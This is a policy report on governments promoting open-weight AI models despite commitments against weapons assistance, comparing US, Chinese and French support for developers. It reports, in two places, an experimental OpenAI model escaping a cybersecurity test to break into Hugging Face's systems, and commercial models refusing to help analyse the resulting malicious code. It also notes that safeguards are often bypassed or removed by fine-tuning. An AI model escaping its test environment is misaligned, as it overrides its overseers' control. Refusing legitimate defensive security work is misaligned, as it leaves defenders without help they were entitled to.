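# Government promotion of open-weight AI and commitments against weapons assistance

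## Open-weight models and the promise not to help build weapons

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, run and alter. The United States, China and France all promote such models, and all three have promised, in treaties or political pledges, not to help others acquire weapons of mass destruction. These policies are in tension because a government cannot take back a published model that turns out to give dangerous help, or see what people do with their copies.

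Governments support open models, but within limits. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" are promoting open AI, and that Washington treats advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable. But in July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in such models. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

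### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, which hold whatever the model has learned. During training, the developer's computers run examples through the model and repeatedly make small adjustments to the numbers until the outputs are good enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the trained model is a set of files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

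Publishing the weights therefore lets others use the trained model without paying for the training. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. A hospital can adapt one to medical note-taking without sending patient data to another company, and speakers of a minority language can train one to handle their language. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

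People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, also has one for AI. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, an open source AI system must come with its parameters, its training code, all the training data its makers can legally share and a detailed description of the rest, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia and OLMo, two models from non-profit research groups, met it, but Llama 2, from Meta, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did not.

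The distinction matters less for weapons risk than for checking what a model has learned, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model. Without the training data, outsiders cannot easily tell what dangerous material it has learned from.

### Four differences from a hosted model

The weights of a hosted model stay on its provider's computers. Customers use the model through a website, an app or an interface that lets other software send it requests, and some providers let customers retrain a version of it on those computers. Keeping the weights lets the provider monitor users, refuse them service, correct the model later and recall it. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up these controls.

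The provider of a hosted model can inspect what users ask and what the model returns. Anthropic runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so its developer cannot see the queries or responses. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that outsiders may struggle to detect even that a model has been altered unless the person who altered it uploads the result.

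**Refusal of service.** A provider that hosts a model can block a request or close an account. A publisher of weights has weaker options. It can train the model to decline dangerous requests and forbid misuse in the licence, but users can undo the training, and licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

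Refusals can also hinder defensive security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face wanted to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions got in the way, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

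Developers keep finding flaws in models after release. A provider that hosts a model can fix its own copy, and every customer gets the fixed version. A developer that publishes weights can release a new version, but nobody has to install it, and products built on the old one keep its flaws.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Publishers of open weights could not carry out such an order because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Hugging Face and similar sites can take the model down, which stops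 many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

Hosting a model does not make it safe. Safeguards against dangerous help can be built into a model or placed around it, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past them at a high rate. Thieves could also copy weights from a provider's servers, although nobody had publicly documented a confirmed case by December 2025. Hosted models therefore have an advantage over open-weight models in monitoring, refusal and correction, but a determined misuser can partly overcome it. Developers can also recall a hosted model, which they cannot do once they have published its weights.

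### Derivative models

Once weights are public, other people use them to make new models, called derivative models. They train the weights further on their own data, merge them with another model's weights, or compress them to run on cheaper machines. Most derivative models have harmless purposes. NTIA gives the example of Security-BERT, a tool for detecting cyber threats built on an open model.

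Open-weight models pose a difficulty for governments because derivatives spread without the original developer's knowledge and may not keep the original's safeguards. A test of the released model therefore covers only one of a growing number of versions. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Researchers are working on ways to mark published weights and to establish whether one model descends from another, but they cannot yet make the marks reliably survive modification.

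### Weapons assistance and uplift

Weapons assistance here means help from an AI system with making or using biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, or with serious cyberattacks where a government's commitment names them. A model gives weapons assistance if it helps someone overcome an obstacle in producing a weapon, but not if it explains general science such as how vaccines work.

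How much such help matters is usually measured by uplift, which is how much using a model improves a person's ability to complete a harmful task. Suppose forty people who have never repaired a car each try to replace a clutch. Twenty have a manual and the internet, and the other twenty also have a mechanic on the telephone. If five succeed without the mechanic and twelve succeed with one, the mechanic's uplift is seven more successes per twenty people. An uplift study has the same design, with an AI model in place of the mechanic.

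A model can provide uplift without adding much risk if people could already get the same help for free elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and other sources. Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure can mislead when releases come in series, since many small additions, each acceptable alone, may add up to a large one. The subject has become pressing. They report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

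### Certification and verification

Between states, certification is a government's formal statement that it complies with a commitment, together with the evidence it offers. In verification, others check that statement. For example, a landlord certifies that a flat's smoke alarms work by signing a paper that says so and attaching the receipt for new batteries, and the tenant verifies this by pressing the test button.

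Arms control has a settled procedure for checking compliance. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides it into three stages: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the data, and judging whether a party has complied. The judgement is often political as well as technical. The paper also lists sixteen verification principles that the UN Disarmament Commission drew up in 1988 and the General Assembly endorsed. One requires verification to be able to supply "clear and convincing evidence of compliance or non-compliance" in good time, and another requires it to cover all relevant weapons, facilities, locations and activities. These requirements are hard to meet for published weights because, unlike a chemical plant with an address that inspectors can visit, copies of a model sit on an unknown number of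 machines whose owners nobody has listed.

Where no treaty provides for inspection, a state can still try to prove its compliance to an international audience by taking measures on its own initiative. Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig call this demonstrative verification in UNIDIR's *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025). To work, the measures need a detailed protocol and open data instead of intelligence estimates, and may need independent observers, according to the summary in *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025).

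### What a government can truthfully say

A government encourages releases that it cannot take back, and it has promised to prevent a certain kind of help. What can it truthfully say about its compliance? It might try any of these statements:

- "Nobody has used a model released with our support to work on a weapon." No government can know this, because nobody watches what runs on private machines. Silence is poor evidence too: Özcan and colleagues caution against reading the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as a sign of safety.
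- "No model released with our support could give such help." This rests on tests before release, and on a forecast about derivative models that do not exist yet. The most searching evidence comes from a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which evaluators retrain a model to be as dangerous as they can make it. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. In the United States a government body could run such tests itself: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models.
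- "Before each release we took reasonable measures to prevent such help." A government can back this with documents. Whether it is enough depends on what the government promised.

The last statement matches the legal standard of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures against harm by people under its jurisdiction. A swimming pool owner who must employ a lifeguard has this kind of duty. Having to guarantee that nobody ever drowned would be a far heavier duty, and few owners could honestly promise to meet it.

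Whether promoting open-weight models conflicts with a promise not to help build weapons is a separate question from whether a government can show that it keeps the promise. The first depends on what the government does and what it has promised, since encouraging a release might count as giving the forbidden help or as failing to prevent it. The second depends on the evidence it can give to people who do not trust it. A state could test every model carefully and hold back the dangerous ones, yet have little to show a suspicious rival, particularly if publishing the tests would itself reveal weapons knowledge. A government may also have many favourable test reports on a model that someone has since made dangerous.

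Three positions have formed on what governments should do. Hedlin wants the United States to lead in developing safer open-weight models, and an article in Just Security warns that shutting down American work on them would push the world towards Chinese ones. A more cautious group accepts open release only for models whose capabilities fall below a danger threshold; Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. A third group would control the materials and laboratories that a weapon-maker needs and leave model releases unrestricted. They can point to NTIA's observation that design information may not be the highest barrier, since someone must still physically produce the agent. The three groups disagree about how much a release adds to the risk, whether safeguards last once the weights are public, and whether national rules reach such releases. They also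 disagree about what the promises require, what a government could certify and who could check it.

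## How the United States, China and France support open-weight developers

Private companies publish nearly all of the leading open-weight models, and the three governments back those companies in quite different ways. The degree of backing may affect how far a government answers for a release. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's own mainly when the state directs or controls it, so a government that merely allows a release stands in a different position from one that orders it. A closely involved government can also ask more of the developer, such as a test before publication. State involvement comes in roughly five degrees:

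- Permitting: the government could try to restrict publication but does not.
- Praising: ministers and official documents recommend open models in general, or one company's models.
- Procuring: public bodies choose the models for their own work and usually pay for installation or support.
- Funding: the state gives the developer money, computing time or cheap credit.
- Owning: a public body holds shares in the developer.

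A government can support a developer in several ways at once, and more involvement does not always bring more influence. A defence ministry that is a company's biggest customer may have more say than a public bank that owns a few per cent of its shares.

### The American Action Plan

The main statement of American policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three officials signed it that July: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. In a section on open-source and open-weight AI, the White House argues that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, that many businesses and public bodies hold sensitive data they cannot send to one, and that academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also wants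 the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values", because open models could become worldwide standards in some areas of business and in academic research.

The White House leaves developers to decide whether to publish their models. It says the government should create "a supportive environment for open models" and lists five measures for doing so.

Most of the White House's measures concern access to computing power. Buying a lot of it often requires a long contract with a large cloud company, which many start-ups and most academics cannot afford. The White House wanted federal agencies to help create a market in which people could buy computing time for immediate use, or agree a price now for later delivery, as they already can with oil or wheat. It also wanted technology companies to contribute more to the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation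 (NSF) pilot that gives researchers computing time, data and models. The NSF would prepare to run the pilot permanently.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was to write a new national plan for AI research, and NTIA was to bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

These measures amount to praise with some indirect funding. None pays a company to publish a model, makes support depend on safety testing, or promotes open models through government procurement. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) reports that the White House did not encourage federal agencies to use open models themselves. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested in 2023 that the government could use its purchasing rules to create a market for open-source technology.

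In 2024, under President Biden, NTIA endorsed open models while calling for more active monitoring of the risks from publishing the weights of the largest ones. The Action Plan's open-weight section also endorses open models but has no monitoring measure. Other parts of the plan cover biosecurity and the evaluation of leading models for national security risks.

### What Washington had done by late 2026

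The Action Plan contained more than 90 measures across all subjects. Its record on open weights is mixed, but GovCIO's *One Year Later* found that several of the measures had become working programmes by the summer of 2026.

The clearest case of public funding is a grant to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit laboratory that makes the OLMo models. The National Science Foundation committed $75 million and the chip company Nvidia another $77 million to a project to build fully open models for American scientists. In 2026 Ai2 announced that the project's first computers, which use Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, were coming into service. Ai2 intends to release the models, its tools and the methods behind them so that other researchers can build on each training run.

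The federal government belongs in the funding category because it paid for the models on the understanding that Ai2 would publish them. But the entire $152 million might not pay for one leading model at the training costs that Bengio and colleagues estimate.

Much larger contributions have gone to science in general. The Genesis Mission is a federal programme, led by the Department of Energy, to speed up research with AI. In October 2026, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). This resembles the partnership with technology companies that the Action Plan proposed, but the consortium works on set scientific challenges, and open-weight developers benefit only indirectly, if at all.

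Other promises were late or hard to trace. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) reported in August that OSTP had still not delivered an AI plan, presumably the research plan the White House had assigned it a year earlier. The same month, the White House named 15 technologies as critical to national security and left open-weight AI off the list. It is also unclear whether NTIA has held its meetings for small businesses, since there is little public sign of them.

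American officials have also promoted open models abroad. At a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers, Kratsios linked them to sovereignty, privacy and customisation, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The Action Plan also recommends export packages combining American hardware, models and applications, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* explains. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, describes Washington's export programmes as "closer to paper than practice" and thinks Nvidia has done more through its own deals with foreign governments.

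The US government supports American open models in particular. Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the administration reportedly considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. But in August the administration planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary vetting of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

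### American models since the plan

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, about two weeks after the White House published the Action Plan. The plan cannot have caused the decision, because OpenAI had announced in March that an open-weight model was coming.

The release did not put the United States ahead. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, examined the 4 December 2025 rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare different models' answers. Twenty-two models from five Chinese laboratories and one from Mistral ranked above the larger gpt-oss model. The Stanford researchers warn that such rankings can be manipulated, but a gap of that size is hard to dismiss.

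More American companies worked on open-weight models in 2026. In October, the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection was preparing a powerful one, according to Olson (2026). On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work. In Amazon's tests, Ergo came first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks. It solved more tasks than the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in Amazon's private software engineering test (65.4% to 58.6%), but scored lower on the public DeepSWE test (74.2% to 77.9%).

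Amazon says it released Ergo because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data, and it does not mention any government role in the decision. The US government permits and praises most American open-weight models but did not pay for them. If it wanted Amazon to withhold a future version of Ergo, it would have no subsidy to withdraw and would have to rely on persuasion, Amazon's interest in federal contracts, or legal powers such as export controls.

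### Why Beijing favours open weights

The Chinese government has supported open-source technology for much longer. Meinhardt and colleagues trace its support for open-source AI back at least to the 2017 national AI plan, which treated open collaboration as a way to combine the strengths of universities, industry and government. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, which encourages universities and research institutes to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they judge academic performance. Because these institutions work under state direction, this encouragement is stronger than praise, but it puts no direct pressure on companies.

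A shortage of computing power is one of China's motives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind (cited in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The four largest American technology companies also spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. By publishing models, Chinese companies get developers around the world to improve them for free.

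Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips because programmers have spent years writing tools for them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any chipmaker can adjust its products to run that model well. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in the spring of 2026. The hardware remains weak, and Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

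Open weights also offer security. Ministries, banks and armed forces that have a model's weights can run it offline and train it on classified data, and no foreign company can cut off their access. Cheung and Wang use this to explain why a Chinese government so concerned with control tolerates open weights. This is only part of the explanation, because a ministry could get the same benefit from a private copy. The wish for free improvements, a market for Chinese chips and influence abroad better explains why the weights are published worldwide.

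In an article with Xu Lei, Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance rules that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". The government may not share this view, but it is consistent with official policy towards developing countries.

### China's offer to developing countries

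Twenty-nine countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The new body is based in Shanghai, and its declared aim is to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries. President Xi made promises in a speech at the conference, and China's state planning agency published an eight-point action plan. Cheung and Wang compare the organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created a decade earlier to lend for development. The new organisation mainly offers access to models that members could already download.

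The offer builds on earlier diplomacy. China's foreign ministry promised to help developing countries in its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in 2023, and the government repeated the promise in the "AI+" plan. It has also presented sharing open models as part of its cooperation with African governments. Chinese officials contrast these efforts with export controls and closed models, usually without naming the United States.

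Chinese companies sell much of what a country needs to use the free weights. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it, and it has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma argues that countries come to depend on the hardware, the training and above all the next model, even though nobody can take the current one away from them. For now the dependence is limited, because a ministry can still switch to an American model fairly easily. Several South-East Asian projects have deliberately used both Chinese and American models.

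People have uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen to Hugging Face, according to a March 2026 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. Cheung and Wang, who cite the figure, describe Qwen as the largest family of models on the platform. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

Meinhardt and colleagues report that between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%. They also report that 63% of the new derivatives on the site in September 2025 came from Chinese models. These figures are only a rough guide to use, because they leave out copies that people never upload, and a downloaded model may never be used. A government that wanted to know what people had done with Qwen would have to examine more than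 100,000 public versions and would miss all the private ones. Alibaba released Qwen3 under a permissive licence, so developers did not need the company's approval to make derivatives.

### Which Chinese developers the state backs

American politicians often treat Chinese AI companies as arms of the state. The evidence differs from company to company.

The Chinese state permitted DeepSeek's releases, then praised the company and soon became a customer. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also funded it. Meinhardt and colleagues found that it apparently succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek models into their systems, according to one report, and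 the company had reportedly installed models on site at some public bodies.

Commercial interest largely explains why Alibaba and Moonshot publish weights. Alibaba is a listed company that was worth about $380 billion in late 2025. Qwen brings customers to its cloud business, which is profitable enough to help justify about $17 billion a year in new infrastructure, by Sharma's account. Moonshot is a private start-up whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, another technology giant. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and its income from selling access to its hosted models has reportedly tripled since K3's release.

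Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is much closer to the state. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and state bodies have invested in it alongside Alibaba and Tencent. Sharma calls it state-backed and reports that it offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure. But it published its models partly for business reasons. It kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and reversed that policy after the success of DeepSeek's R1. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, told an interviewer that openness brings fame, which leads to paying customers, and that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service.

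All of these companies have benefited from broader public spending, which has paid for the education of many of their engineers and for computing infrastructure that AI developers can use. Some local governments now also offer money to AI projects that work with open-source communities. Researchers cited by Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the government has mostly created favourable conditions and has seldom subsidised open-weight developers directly. Calling these companies "subsidised" or "state-backed" can therefore mislead if it suggests that Beijing pays for particular releases.

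Other companies keep models closed, apparently without penalty. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has not published its Doubao models. Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max but has kept the model closed. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish all the weights, while managers cared more about income. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's best-known defenders of closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 under competitive pressure. ByteDance's refusal to publish and Alibaba's internal dispute suggest that Beijing has not ordered companies to publish their models.

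Beijing nevertheless has a great deal of power over all of them, whoever owns the shares. In late 2020 it began a severe crackdown on the technology industry. It has reportedly restricted the travel of some DeepSeek executives. Cheung and Wang report that in 2026 the Ministry of Commerce called in Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting their most capable models. Officials there suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Chinese scholars are discussing security reviews that would depend on a model's capability.

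The Chinese state mostly permits the releases of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which is the lowest degree of involvement. But permitting a release is more of a choice for a government that can summon a company's managers and expect them to comply than for one with few such powers. This makes it harder to judge responsibility by the degree of support.

### France and Mistral

France has one leading open-weight developer, Mistral, and the French government is involved with it at every level of the scale. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the company in Paris in 2023.

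France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, was among the investors when Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, within weeks of its founding. Bpifrance invested again in September 2025, in a €1.7 billion round. Mistral's announcement of that round names the Dutch chip-equipment company ASML as the lead investor, with €1.3 billion, and lists Bpifrance alongside American venture capital firms and Nvidia. The French state therefore owns a minority share of Mistral through a bank that invests on commercial terms. This gives the state information and some influence, but no power to veto a model release on its own.

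Bpifrance has also supported Mistral's access to computing power. In May 2025 it joined Mistral, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, in a plan to build a very large data-centre campus near Paris.

France paid for an open-weight model before Mistral existed. In 2021 and 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained a multilingual model called BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. French research bodies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million. BigScience published the weights under a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses. BLOOM and the models in the American Ai2 project have the most direct public funding of any in this section.

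The French armed forces are an important customer for Mistral. In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with the company, a contract that sets the terms for later orders. It gives the armed forces and the ministry's departments access to Mistral's models, software and services. The agreement also covers public bodies linked to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. The ministry emphasised French control over the technology, and the systems are to run on French infrastructure.

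Civilian agencies buy from Mistral as well. France Travail, the public employment service, works with the company on tools for its advisers. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, the French and German governments announced that they would work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration. They aimed for a framework agreement in 2026.

French leaders have promoted Mistral by name. Shortly before the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Macron urged television viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, instead of ChatGPT. At the summit, France helped launch Current AI, a foundation for open AI projects in the public interest, with an initial $400 million from governments, charities and companies. The summit's closing declaration, which China signed and the United States did not, called for AI to be open,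 inclusive and safe.

France also defended developers like Mistral when the European Union negotiated its AI Act. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. They opposed binding rules for these models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder, argued publicly against strict rules. The final law still included binding rules for general-purpose models, with lighter ones for many open-source models.

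Macron objected that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, and he repeated the objection after the deal in December 2023. France's main motives were, and still are, sovereignty and industrial policy, which do not always require open weights. Mistral sold its first Large model only as a hosted model in February 2024, and it kept the weights of Medium 3 private in 2025. The French government continued to support the company, which suggests that the government cares more about having a strong French developer than about openness.

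Mistral returned to open weights for its largest models with Large 3 in December 2025. In late October 2026 it published the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. In Amazon's comparison, Large 4 solved 59.1% of the tasks in DeepSWE, well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo.

France could make its support conditional more easily than the United States could. It has a shareholding in Mistral, defence and civil contracts with the company, and a law that lets it block foreign takeovers of companies in sensitive technologies, including AI. It could require weapons-related tests in the next defence contract. Using this leverage could harm Mistral, and France has no comparable developer to turn to.

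### The three governments compared

| | Main motives | Main instruments | Leverage over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Worldwide standards on American terms; competition with China; research and start-ups | Praise in the Action Plan; public money for Ai2; permission for commercial releases | Little through funding, except at Ai2; some through federal contracts and export controls |
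| China | Making up for scarce computing power; a market for Chinese chips; independence from foreign suppliers; influence in developing countries | Praise in national plans; use by local governments; state investment in Zhipu; diplomacy through the World AI Cooperation Organization | Strong over every company, mainly through regulation and informal pressure |
| France | Independence from American technology; a national industry | Bpifrance's shares in Mistral; defence and civil contracts; promotion by the president; lobbying for lighter European rules | Considerable over Mistral as shareholder and customer, but costly to use because France has no substitute |

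## The case that leading in open-weight models serves security

Governments support open-weight models mostly for economic and strategic reasons, but many defenders of the policy also believe that it makes the world safer. Supporters in the American government, industry and think tanks stress different points. Put together, their argument runs:

1. Capable open-weight models will exist whatever any one country does.
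2. The country whose models others adopt will shape the safeguards and technical standards that come with them.
3. Public weights let defenders and outside researchers inspect models, test them and use them against attackers.
4. Dependence on a few providers of hosted models is itself a security risk.
5. A government should judge its policy by how much danger remains in the world, whoever's models contribute to it.

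If all five premises hold, a country that can make safer open models than its rivals should publish them, and doing so helps it keep its promises about weapons. Evidence can mostly settle the first four premises. The conclusion also depends on the fifth, a value judgement that supporters seldom state and that others could reject, just as a pharmacist may refuse to sell a poison even though the shop next door sells it.

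### The industry letter

The most widely signed version of the argument is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July. Its 25 original signers did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. By 2 August it had 235 signers, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Google also joined, but Anthropic is not on the published list.

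Most of the letter concerns competition and cost. On security, the signers argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they think a ban is the wrong response. They ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions".

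The signers' security case is about cyberattacks, and it would need further argument to cover anything else. They never mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Many of them also stand to gain, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers.

### Whether others would publish anyway

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports this claim with an example from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave access only to a small group of organisations. Within weeks, according to R Street's *Model Panic*, two security firms got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. R Street concludes that restricting a model does not stop the capability from spreading.

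The case is suggestive, but the firms were searching programs in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is probably easier than searching a program nobody has checked.

The claim is hardest to dispute for models that people have already downloaded. It is easier to dispute for future models, because few companies can afford to train the best ones and a government can pressure those companies. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the overseas deployment of models containing them. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

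R Street expected a change of this kind and argues that it would make American open models more important, because they would perhaps be the only ones that neither government controls. But an American release might then give someone building a weapon something they couldn't get elsewhere, and the US government could no longer say that others would have published it anyway.

### Adoption and influence

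Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, so they will build on open ones. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, the country that supplies those models gains lasting influence over security, standards and trust. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and Qwen alone has more than 200,000 derivatives. The 41% share is far higher than Meinhardt and colleagues found for the year to August 2025, although the two counts may use different methods.

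In late 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's Llama models, and some in Congress wanted tighter restrictions. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* replied that the Llama model was already old and that China had its own models that matched or beat American ones. It argued that policymakers should instead ask whether the world would rely on American or Chinese AI.

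In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House gives another reason to lead. It expects the risks in leading American models to preview what adversaries will soon have, and it wants CAISI to test those models for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to lead in AI and to test the models, but a country could do both without publishing any weights.

A country probably gains some influence when others adopt its models. The choice of supplier may also affect safety for people who use a model as released. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safety rules. Whether American influence is better than Chinese influence in other respects is partly a question of values, and an Indonesian ministry may answer it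 differently from the US government.

Leading in open-weight models may also increase the risk. To win users from Qwen or Kimi, an American model has to be better in some way. If it is cheaper, or better at Swahili, it may be no more useful to someone building a weapon. But if it is better at science and programming in general, it may give more dangerous help than any model already public. In that case, releasing it would add to the risk even though other open models exist.

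### Inspection and dependence on a few providers

Anyone, including government evaluators, can test a model whose weights are public. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, a response to reports that Washington might restrict Chinese models, warns that restrictions would make the models "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else". Whether that happened would depend on how Washington wrote the rules, since a ban on commercial use could still let CAISI and university laboratories study the models.

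The best evidence that defenders need open weights is the break-in at Hugging Face. American models carried out the attack, and commercial American models refused to help analyse it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that Hugging Face investigated the attack using Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

This evidence does not transfer easily to biological weapons. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, but a health service that learns of a new pathogen may wait months for a vaccine. Defenders gain less from having the same model as the attacker when they need much longer to respond.

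The letter's signers also argue that hosted models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies provide most advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. Brookings adds that those companies could gain too much influence over their regulators.

Customers felt the effects of this dependence in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. R Street reports that the models were down worldwide for 18 days and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. The episode leaves little doubt that relying on a single provider is risky. How much weapons risk a country should accept to avoid such interruptions is a value judgement.

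### The sovereignty argument

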